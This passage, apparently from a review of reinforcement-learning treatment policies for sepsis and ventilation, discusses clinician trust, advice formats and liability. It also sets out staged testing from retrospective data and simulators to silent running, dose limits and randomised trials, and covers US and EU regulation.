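*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports usable data from eye-tracking glasses worn by 19 of these physicians, half of the group. They fixed their gaze on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation. The physicians looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that was not significant in such a small sample. Festor and colleagues add that the physicians did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice.

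The explanations included the gap in Q-values between treatments, the predicted change in mortality, the most important inputs and the most influential past patients. However, each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so they could hardly help a physician tell the two apart. The experiment therefore does not show whether an accurate explanation of an unsafe dose would have helped physicians recognize that it was unsafe.

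Other experiments give little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for sepsis patients on a computer. AI advice shifted their fluid doses by an average of 90 mL/h compared with doctors who received no advice. The shift was almost the same, 85 mL/h, when the advice came with a list of important inputs. Doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, an experiment on choosing antidepressants, five specialists had determined which recommendations were correct for each case. Nagendran and colleagues report that explanations did not protect clinicians from the incorrect ones.

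Colleagues can make a physician more or less likely to stop an unsafe AI dose. Each physician in the simulation had two unsafe cases, and in one of them a nurse made up to three scripted attempts to talk the physician out of stopping the AI's doses. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and let an unsafe dose go ahead. But junior physicians asked for a senior opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior physicians. Asking would protect patients only if a senior doctor were available and recognised the error.

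### Ignoring, trusting or negotiating

Real recommendations are rarely as extreme as those in the simulation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) retrained the AI Clinician on MIMIC-IV and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians. They chose four patients for whom the model's recommendation differed from the most common treatment. Each clinician treated one patient without the AI and three with it, while thinking aloud.

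Of 24 clinicians, seven ignored the AI's advice in every case, and two always accepted at least part of it. Three either followed it completely or dismissed it, depending on how certain they already were. The other 12 adapted the advice, for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, or by giving fluids first and waiting to see whether the patient improved. Clinicians chose the AI's treatment in about 42% of cases when they saw its recommendation and 33% when they did not. Explanations raised their ratings of the AI's usefulness but not their agreement with it.

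The clinicians judged the advice mainly by comparing it with guidelines and their own habits. One said that a recommended 75 mL of fluid over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her". Eleven wanted to collect more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. These checks can test part of a recommendation using information that the program doesn't have, but they cannot show whether the recommended dose improves survival.

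One clinician suggested that a system could earn trust by matching 95% of that clinician's decisions. But it could improve care only in the remaining 5%, where its record of agreement doesn't show whether it is right.

### The less usual the advice, the harder it is to judge

Suppose a policy disagrees with a doctor in 20 of 100 decisions. Its dose is better in 12 of them and worse in eight, always by the same amount. If the doctor rejects all 20 recommendations, the policy has no effect. If the doctor follows them all, the net gain is four improved decisions. More generally:

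net benefit = a · G − b · H

A doctor who cannot tell the policy's better recommendations from its worse ones will follow the same share of each. Following the policy then helps only if the total gain available from the better recommendations is larger than the total harm from the worse ones. Establishing this requires evidence about the policy's effect on many patients, which examining one patient cannot provide.

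The doctor's judgement adds value if the doctor follows good recommendations at a higher rate (a) than bad ones (b). At the simulation's rates, the doctor would follow 71% of the good recommendations and 17% of the bad ones, for a net gain of about seven decisions. But those rates apply to doses chosen to look wrong to most doctors. A policy trained on confounded records can recommend a low vasopressor dose that looks reasonable but is harmful. A dose that improves on usual care may also look as strange as a dangerous one. Doctors who reject every unusual recommendation will therefore prevent the most extreme errors but lose the policy's most valuable departures from usual care. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma".

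The advice may also be weakest where it departs most from usual care. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that finds 100 similar cases in the records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them, rather than using Q-learning. In 6,928 patients, its vasopressor choices matched the clinicians' 91% of the time, and its value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 2.97 points above theirs on a scale where survival was worth 15. For patients whose plausible treatments varied widely, agreement fell to 82% and the estimated value was 1.43 points below the clinicians'. The confidence interval for the last figure included zero, but the drop compared with other patients was significant.

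Clinicians may most want help when they cannot check the recommendation. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine first steps in sepsis but more open to it for later decisions about fluids and vasopressors. That group is too small to represent the profession.

### Does the form of the advice matter?

The 2026 study by Sivaraman and colleagues also tested three ways of presenting this model's advice to 228 American critical care physicians. The six cases were deliberately complex, and the model's advice on them was often poor. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment without seeing the model's output, and the researchers counted how often physicians chose a top-rated one:

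| Advice shown | Top-rated treatment chosen | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice was significantly better than none, although a single recommendation was significantly better than a list of treatments to avoid. Physicians who saw one recommendation chose exactly that treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% without advice. The increase was similar for good and poor advice, so physicians sometimes relied on the recommendation too much. They also sometimes improved on poor advice by choosing a similar treatment, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor plan. Some wrote that a surprising recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

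This experiment can't show whether physicians recognise advice that is better than expert practice. The specialists' ratings defined the right answer, so a treatment they rated poorly would count as a mistake even if it would save more lives.

### Comparing the remedies

**Offering several doses** is accurate when the data cannot show which is best, but physicians in this experiment did no better with options to consider than with no advice. Some found it frustrating to receive opposing options with similar confidence. The options were the treatments with the lowest predicted mortality, so the experiment did not test a set of doses known to be about equally good. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) observed 25 junior specialists treating four complex sepsis cases. When the display showed no meaningful difference between treatments, some felt reassured and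 followed their usual practice. That reassurance is justified only if the data were sufficient to detect a difference.

**Showing similar patients** gives doctors something concrete to examine. In the same study, the displays for one patient mentioned diuretics, and 12 of the 19 doctors who saw them considered these drugs, compared with one of the six who saw no AI. But information about what other clinicians did can also lead doctors to return to usual care. In four cases, participants abandoned a plan after learning that few clinicians had chosen it. This may prevent a mistake, but it can also lead a doctor to reject a useful departure from usual care. The outcomes of similar patients may be confounded, so they cannot settle which plan is better.

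Showing uncertainty can encourage doctors to collect information before committing to a dose. When Sivaraman and colleagues displayed a moderate risk of needing vasopressors, one doctor decided to give a small amount of fluid and observe the response. The dose recommendations in the London experiments came without a range. An ordinary confidence interval would have shown doctors the uncertainty from small samples, but not the error from confounding.

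**Withholding advice** is the safest response to very thin data, though clinicians may dislike it. Some of the displays gave no estimate if fewer than ten of the 100 most similar patients had received the treatment. Participants found this unhelpful when they were considering that treatment. But their frustration is a poor reason to lower the threshold, because even ten patients are too few to rule out chance.

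These remedies work best in combination. The program could withhold advice when data are scarce, list several doses when the data don't clearly favour one, and recommend a single dose only when the evidence supports it. It could also wait to give its advice until the doctor has chosen a dose. *Precision medicine in sepsis*, a recent review, proposes using AI to flag disagreement with the clinician's assessment, and testing any treatment recommendation in randomised comparisons.

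### Who is responsible for the dose?

Festor and colleagues note that a human usually still makes the final choice when AI supports a decision. Following unusual advice can be riskier for the doctor than overriding it. In their eye-tracking paper, Nagendran and colleagues point out that doctors who are reluctant to use AI tend to fall back on standard care, which carries less medico-legal risk. If a patient dies after an unusual dose, the doctor has to justify a choice based on a calculation they could not check. A doctor who overrides the advice can point to the guidelines, even if the recommended dose would have saved the patient.

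Fear of liability can lead clinicians to rely too little on a good policy in the few cases where it could help. Festor and colleagues suggest that researchers could define unsafe recommendations partly as those that might make the user liable. This would be a practical way to detect gross errors, but it would also make a beneficial departure from usual care more likely to count as unsafe.

Doctors can reasonably take responsibility for what they can check, such as whether the lactate result is current and whether the dose is plainly dangerous for this patient. They cannot establish at the bedside that a policy's unusual doses improve survival on average. The developer and the hospital should have evidence of that benefit before they ask a doctor to act on the advice. In the 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues, several clinicians said their trust would depend on credible evidence that the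 system improved outcomes.

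## What testing is needed before use on patients?

Few teams have tested a learned treatment policy on patients. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, only three included a prospective human trial. Those trials had 36 patients in total, and none involved sepsis. Two other studies, both on blood glucose control, used a simulated environment, and the remaining 45 relied entirely on historical records.

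### Three trials with 36 patients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained an insulin-dosing system on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. Unlike a deep Q-network, the system learns a model of how a patient's glucose responds and uses it to plan doses, while a separate term in the loss keeps the doses close to doctors' prescriptions. In a trial, 16 inpatients received its doses for up to five days. Doctors reviewed the doses twice a day and could reject them. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24, time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

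The trial had no control group, and ordinary care might have done equally well. Wang and colleagues calculated the sample size by assuming that glucose would start at about 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 mmol/L when clinicians adjusted the insulin themselves. It fell by the same amount under the system. The safety evidence is also limited, because zero severe events in 16 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%.

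*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compared learned controllers with standard treatment in four people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in their brains. The controllers adjusted the strength of the electrical pulses every two seconds. At monthly visits, the team alternated sessions of 5 to 20 minutes under learned controllers with sessions of the usual constant stimulation. The learned controllers used 20–55% less energy. Most differences in tremor, hand movement, patients' ratings and brain signals were not statistically significant, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the learned controllers worked about as well as constant stimulation.

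That conclusion is weak because it rests on four patients and about 15 hours of learned stimulation in total. A trial designed to show that a treatment is no worse would set the largest acceptable loss in advance and require the confidence interval to exclude any larger loss. The team also added each visit's recordings to the training data before the next visit, so the controllers got feedback on their own choices, unlike a network trained on fixed hospital records.

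*Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an app that recommends pelvic floor exercises, drinking times and intervals between toilet visits. Sixteen men who had had prostate surgery used it for three months, and their median number of leakage episodes fell from 7 to 4 a day. This trial had no control group either. Incontinence after this surgery typically lasts 3 to 12 months, and 11 of the men were within three months of surgery, so many would probably have improved without the app. Fan and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

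A wrong vasopressor dose in septic shock is much harder to reverse than a bad exercise plan or ten minutes of weak stimulation, so a sepsis policy should pass several stages of testing before it influences any patient's care.

### Records from other hospitals

The first stage is to run the policy, without retraining it, on records from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. This can reveal that the policy depends on one hospital's patients, equipment or testing habits. More recent records can also show the effect of changes in medical practice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* lists such changes among the reasons sepsis tools lose accuracy.

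VentAI, a Q-learning policy for ventilator settings, scored well on a second dataset as well as on its original data. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* reports an estimated return of 83.3 on the original data and 84.1 on the second dataset, which has 25,086 periods of ventilation, compared with 51.1 for clinicians. The policy's score evidently did not depend on one database. But if doctors everywhere choose settings using signs that nobody records, the estimates for both datasets can be wrong in the same direction.

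Two ventilator policies that give conflicting advice can both do well on such a test. VentAI chose small breaths, of 5 to 7.5 mL per kilogram, about three times as often as clinicians did. The policy by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, recommended large breaths more often than clinicians did, and it also had a better estimated outcome than theirs on outside data. The two studies used different methods and patients, so both policies might be right for their own groups. A hospital could not determine which policy to use from a third retrospective estimate.

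### Why VentPilot's extra days are an association

VentPilot, a newer system for ventilator settings, combines offline reinforcement learning with the preferences of intensive care doctors. Its developers published their study in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) summarises the study, which included 4,296 adults. The team used data from 3,002 adults to develop the system, 283 at Seoul National University Hospital for internal testing and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic for external testing.

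The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the days a patient is alive and breathing without a ventilator, usually within a 28-day period. Patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more of these days in the internal group and 3.1 more in the external group. Doctors chose the ventilator settings themselves, and the researchers later measured how similar those settings were to VentPilot's. The researchers did not assign any patients to treatment guided by VentPilot.

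An invented example shows how such a gap can arise without any benefit. Suppose patients with mild lung disease average 24 ventilator-free days and patients with severe disease average 12, whatever the settings. If 65% of the patients with closely matching care have mild disease, compared with 40% of the others, the averages are:

0.65 × 24 + 0.35 × 12 = 19.8 days

0.40 × 24 + 0.60 × 12 = 16.8 days

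The closely matching group has three more ventilator-free days, although the settings made no difference. VentPilot's developers weighted the patients to reduce such imbalances, but weighting cannot correct for unrecorded signs of severity.

Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over the clinicians. Nonalgorithmic points out that this result is expressed in units of the system's reward and is not the source of the 5.0-day figure. Both results rely on the same records and the same assumption about unrecorded differences. The developers call for further clinical evaluation.

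### Simulated patients

In a simulator, unlike in existing patient records, the policy's own choices determine what happens next. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a conservative Q-learning method on "digital twins", computer models that imitate patients with acute respiratory failure. The method consistently outperformed other offline algorithms in these simulations. The abstract describes the evaluation as "at the bedside", although the patients were simulated.

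A good score in a simulator is weaker evidence if the developers trained the policy in that simulator. Nonalgorithmic cites a review of heart-support devices by Li and colleagues, who warn that such a test cannot provide independent confirmation because the policy may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. A simulator built by another team from other data is a fairer test. It is most useful for rejecting policies, since a policy that harms simulated patients under well-understood conditions should not advance toward use on patients.

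### Silent running beside clinicians

In the next stage, the software runs on live patient data, but clinicians do not see its recommendations. Patients receive ordinary care, so the risk is very low.

Silent running can reveal that the policy relied on information that is not available in time. Suppose staff draw a blood sample at 08:00 and the laboratory reports the lactate at 08:50. If the archive stores the result under 08:00, a retrospective test lets the policy use it for a decision at 08:15, when it would not yet be available on the ward. An archive can also be cleaner than live data, which contain readings from disconnected sensors and typing errors that staff correct later.

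This stage also shows how much work the policy would create. VentAI recommended more changes to settings per patient than clinicians made. A ward might not have enough staff to carry them out, and a retrospective estimate of survival would not reveal this.

Specialists can review the stored recommendations without knowing who made them. Wang and colleagues did this with past cases before their trial. Three experts compared the system's insulin plans with the treating doctors' and preferred the system's in 64% of cases in one round and 66% in another at least two weeks later. In a separate comparison, doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units for the system, 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors.

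Expert review is more informative for insulin than for sepsis, because diabetes specialists see the effect of a dose within hours and can learn from it. Sepsis clinicians may agree on a dose that is wrong. Silent running cannot reveal the error, because patients still receive the clinicians' doses and nobody learns what the policy's doses would have done.

### Dangerous recommendations that testing can miss

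Doctors cannot check a deep Q-network by reading it, as they can a short decision tree. Even if each of the network's 47 inputs could only be high or low, there would be 2⁴⁷, or about 141 trillion, combinations. Most of these could not occur in a real patient, but nobody has a list of those that could. Testers therefore have to try the network on a sample of patients, which may miss its worst mistakes.

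Suppose silent running produces 3,000 recommendations and none is dangerous. If they were independent, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, using a 95% upper limit. A patient with 18 decisions would then have a chance of receiving at least one dangerous recommendation of:

1 − 0.999¹⁸ ≈ 1.8%

The real uncertainty is greater because the 3,000 recommendations come from only about 167 patients, with 18 decisions each. Those patients may not include anyone with a rare combination of conditions, such as septic shock with severe heart failure.

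Testers can improve their chances of finding failures by searching for them deliberately. They can give the network extreme blood pressures, remove measurements, enter values in the wrong unit and raise a patient's lactate, as in the audit described earlier. This finds some errors that a random sample would miss, but only the kinds that testers think to look for.

### Hazard analysis and hard dose limits

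A hazard analysis organises that search. Doctors and engineers list the ways in which the system could harm a patient, trace the possible causes of each, add a safeguard and then test whether the safeguard works. For a sepsis policy, part of the list might look like this:

| Hazard | Possible cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor for a patient with very low pressure | An old pressure reading carried forward | No recommendation without a recent reading |
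| More fluid for a patient with fluid in the lungs | Earlier fluids missing from the state | A limit on total fluid, above which a doctor must decide |
| A vasopressor stopped suddenly | Two doses with nearly equal Q-values swap places | A limit on the change from one step to the next |
| A tenfold overdose | A weight or dose in the wrong unit | A maximum dose |

A separate program should check the network's output against the dose limits. It blocks dangerous doses even if the network's Q-values are badly wrong, whereas a penalty in the reward only discourages them during training.

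The human trials used several such limits. In the Parkinson's study, the controller could choose only a percentage of the amplitude clinicians had set, so it could never exceed it. Fan and colleagues kept changes to the exercise plan within preset ranges, let clinicians enter restrictions for individual patients, and sent uncertain recommendations to a clinician for review.

Limits can also cause harm. A patient in deep shock may need more noradrenaline than the maximum allows. If the software lowers the network's dose to the limit and displays the result as its recommendation, a doctor may think the network chose that dose. Giving no recommendation and showing which limit the network exceeded would be safer. A maximum dose also cannot catch an ordinary dose that is wrong for the patient. In the earlier example of 200 patients with hidden differences in severity, the harmful recommendation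 was the low vasopressor dose, which would pass every check in the table.

### Supervised use

After these checks, doctors can start to see the recommendations and decide whether to follow them. This is the first stage in which the policy can affect patients. It shows how doctors respond under real workloads, which simulated cases can only approximate, and whether the policy's recommendations remain sensible after the doses it recommended earlier have changed a patient's condition.

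Before the insulin trial, endocrinologists reviewed 40 of the system's plans at the bedside and used the ones they accepted. At a second review, after working with the system for at least two weeks, they adopted 77.5% of the plans, clearly more than at the first. In the trial, doctors adopted 90.2%. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust, but it could also mean that doctors had begun to check the plans less carefully. Adoption rates alone cannot distinguish between the two. Researchers could find out by recording why doctors reject recommendations and having other specialists review a sample of the accepted ones.

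If a system includes a patient model, another early check is to compare the model's forecasts with patients' actual results. On past records, Wang and colleagues' model had an average forecast error of 2.1 to 2.3 mmol/L. If the error grew once doctors began following its doses, the model would probably have learned a pattern that came from clinicians' habits rather than from the effect of insulin. A deep Q-network can't be checked this way because it outputs only the value of each dose.

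The first patients treated under supervision need close protection. Gao and colleagues had an investigational device exemption from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and approval from an ethics board, and clinical experts supervised every session. A sepsis study should also start with a few patients, have a senior doctor available and set its stopping rules in advance. Such a study can detect frequent or obvious harm, but if mortality under ordinary care is 15%, 50 patients would be far too few to show whether a policy saves lives.

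### The randomised trial

Random assignment is the only stage of testing that accounts for unrecorded causes of both treatment and outcome. If chance decides which patients receive care guided by the policy, the groups are otherwise the same on average, even in factors that nobody recorded.

The number of patients needed depends on how much the policy lowers mortality. For a standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level, the number in each group is about:

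n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the mortality rates in the two groups. The last two rows of the table use the retrospective estimates from Lee and colleagues' diuretic study:

| Policy and patients | Mortality, usual care | Mortality, with policy | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, large benefit | 15% | 10% | 680 |
| Sepsis, modest benefit | 15% | 13% | 4,700 |
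| Diuretic, only the two states where the policy differs | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1,800 |
| Diuretic, all patients | 6.2% | 5.7% | 35,000 |

A trial of the diuretic policy would be practical if it included only patients for whom the advice differs from usual practice. The hospital had 2,152 such admissions in its test year, so it could enroll the 3,600 patients needed in about 20 months if every eligible patient took part. A trial of all patients would need almost 20 times as many, because most would receive the same treatment in both groups. The retrospective estimate of the benefit may be too high, in which case even the smaller trial would need more than 3,600.

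A sepsis trial has a further complication. A doctor who sees the policy's advice for one patient may treat the next patient in the same way, even if that patient is in the control group. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole wards or hospitals. But patients in the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, the required number almost doubles:

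1 + (100 − 1) × 0.01 = 1.99

A third group could receive care based on a short written rule, such as starting vasopressors earlier in patients who meet set criteria. If that group did as well as the one guided by the network, the hospital could use the rule instead, which is easier to check.

### What happens when the network changes

A trial tests one version of a network. If the developers retrain it on a few hundred new patients, or on the same patients with another random seed, it may recommend different doses, and the trial's result may no longer apply. This problem already arose in the Parkinson's study, where the team tested two to four learned controllers on each trial day and adjusted or replaced them between visits. The results are therefore better evidence about the training procedure than about any one controller.

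Developers should therefore fix the network's weights before the trial and keep them fixed afterwards. Before replacing the network, they can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and count the recommendations that differ. Specialists can review each difference if there are 50 in 10,000 cases, but if there are 2,000, the new version is effectively another policy and should go back to silent running. It would need a new trial if the differences affect the patients who benefited in the first one. A readable policy makes this comparison easier because doctors can see which rule changed.

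Medical practice can change even while the network's weights stay fixed, so the hospital has to keep monitoring outcomes. Using the policy can also make its replacement harder to train. If doctors follow 90% of its recommendations, later records will contain few patients who received any other treatment, leaving less data for comparing treatments when the next network is trained.

### Why warning tools are easier to test

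Some software only warns that a patient may be developing sepsis and leaves the treatment to the doctor. As with a mortality model, hospitals can use ordinary records to check its predictions against what happened. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an independent test of this kind found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% for the widely used Epic Sepsis Model. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would detect 33, miss 67 and raise about 242 false alarms.

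Showing that a warning helps patients takes more evidence. The same review describes TREWS, a warning system studied in more than 590,000 patient encounters. When clinicians responded to an alert within three hours, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. The review treats this as evidence of benefit, but response times were not randomly assigned. Busy wards may respond late and also have worse outcomes for other reasons.

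A treatment policy also has to improve doctors' decisions, but the records can't be used for an equivalent first check because they don't include outcomes for doses that patients did not receive.

### US and EU rules

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision software for health professionals from its definition of a medical device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. An opaque sepsis policy would have difficulty meeting this condition, and a list of important inputs might not be enough. Software that does not meet the conditions is a device and comes under FDA regulation.

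Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, software that informs treatment decisions belongs in the highest risk class, class III, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. This would probably include software for vasopressor dosing. Devices in class III normally need a clinical investigation, though it does not have to be randomised. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds that users of high-risk systems must be able to interpret the output and override it. The Act does not prescribe a method of explanation, and these requirements were not due to apply to medical devices before August 2027.

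Both systems allow updates that developers plan in advance. In the United States, a developer can ask the FDA to authorise a change control plan, and later changes that follow the plan need no new application. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system continues to learn after release, changes the developer specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial. For a treatment policy trained on few patients, such a plan would need to limit how many recommendations an update may change, because overall accuracy could stay the same while the doses for some patients changed.
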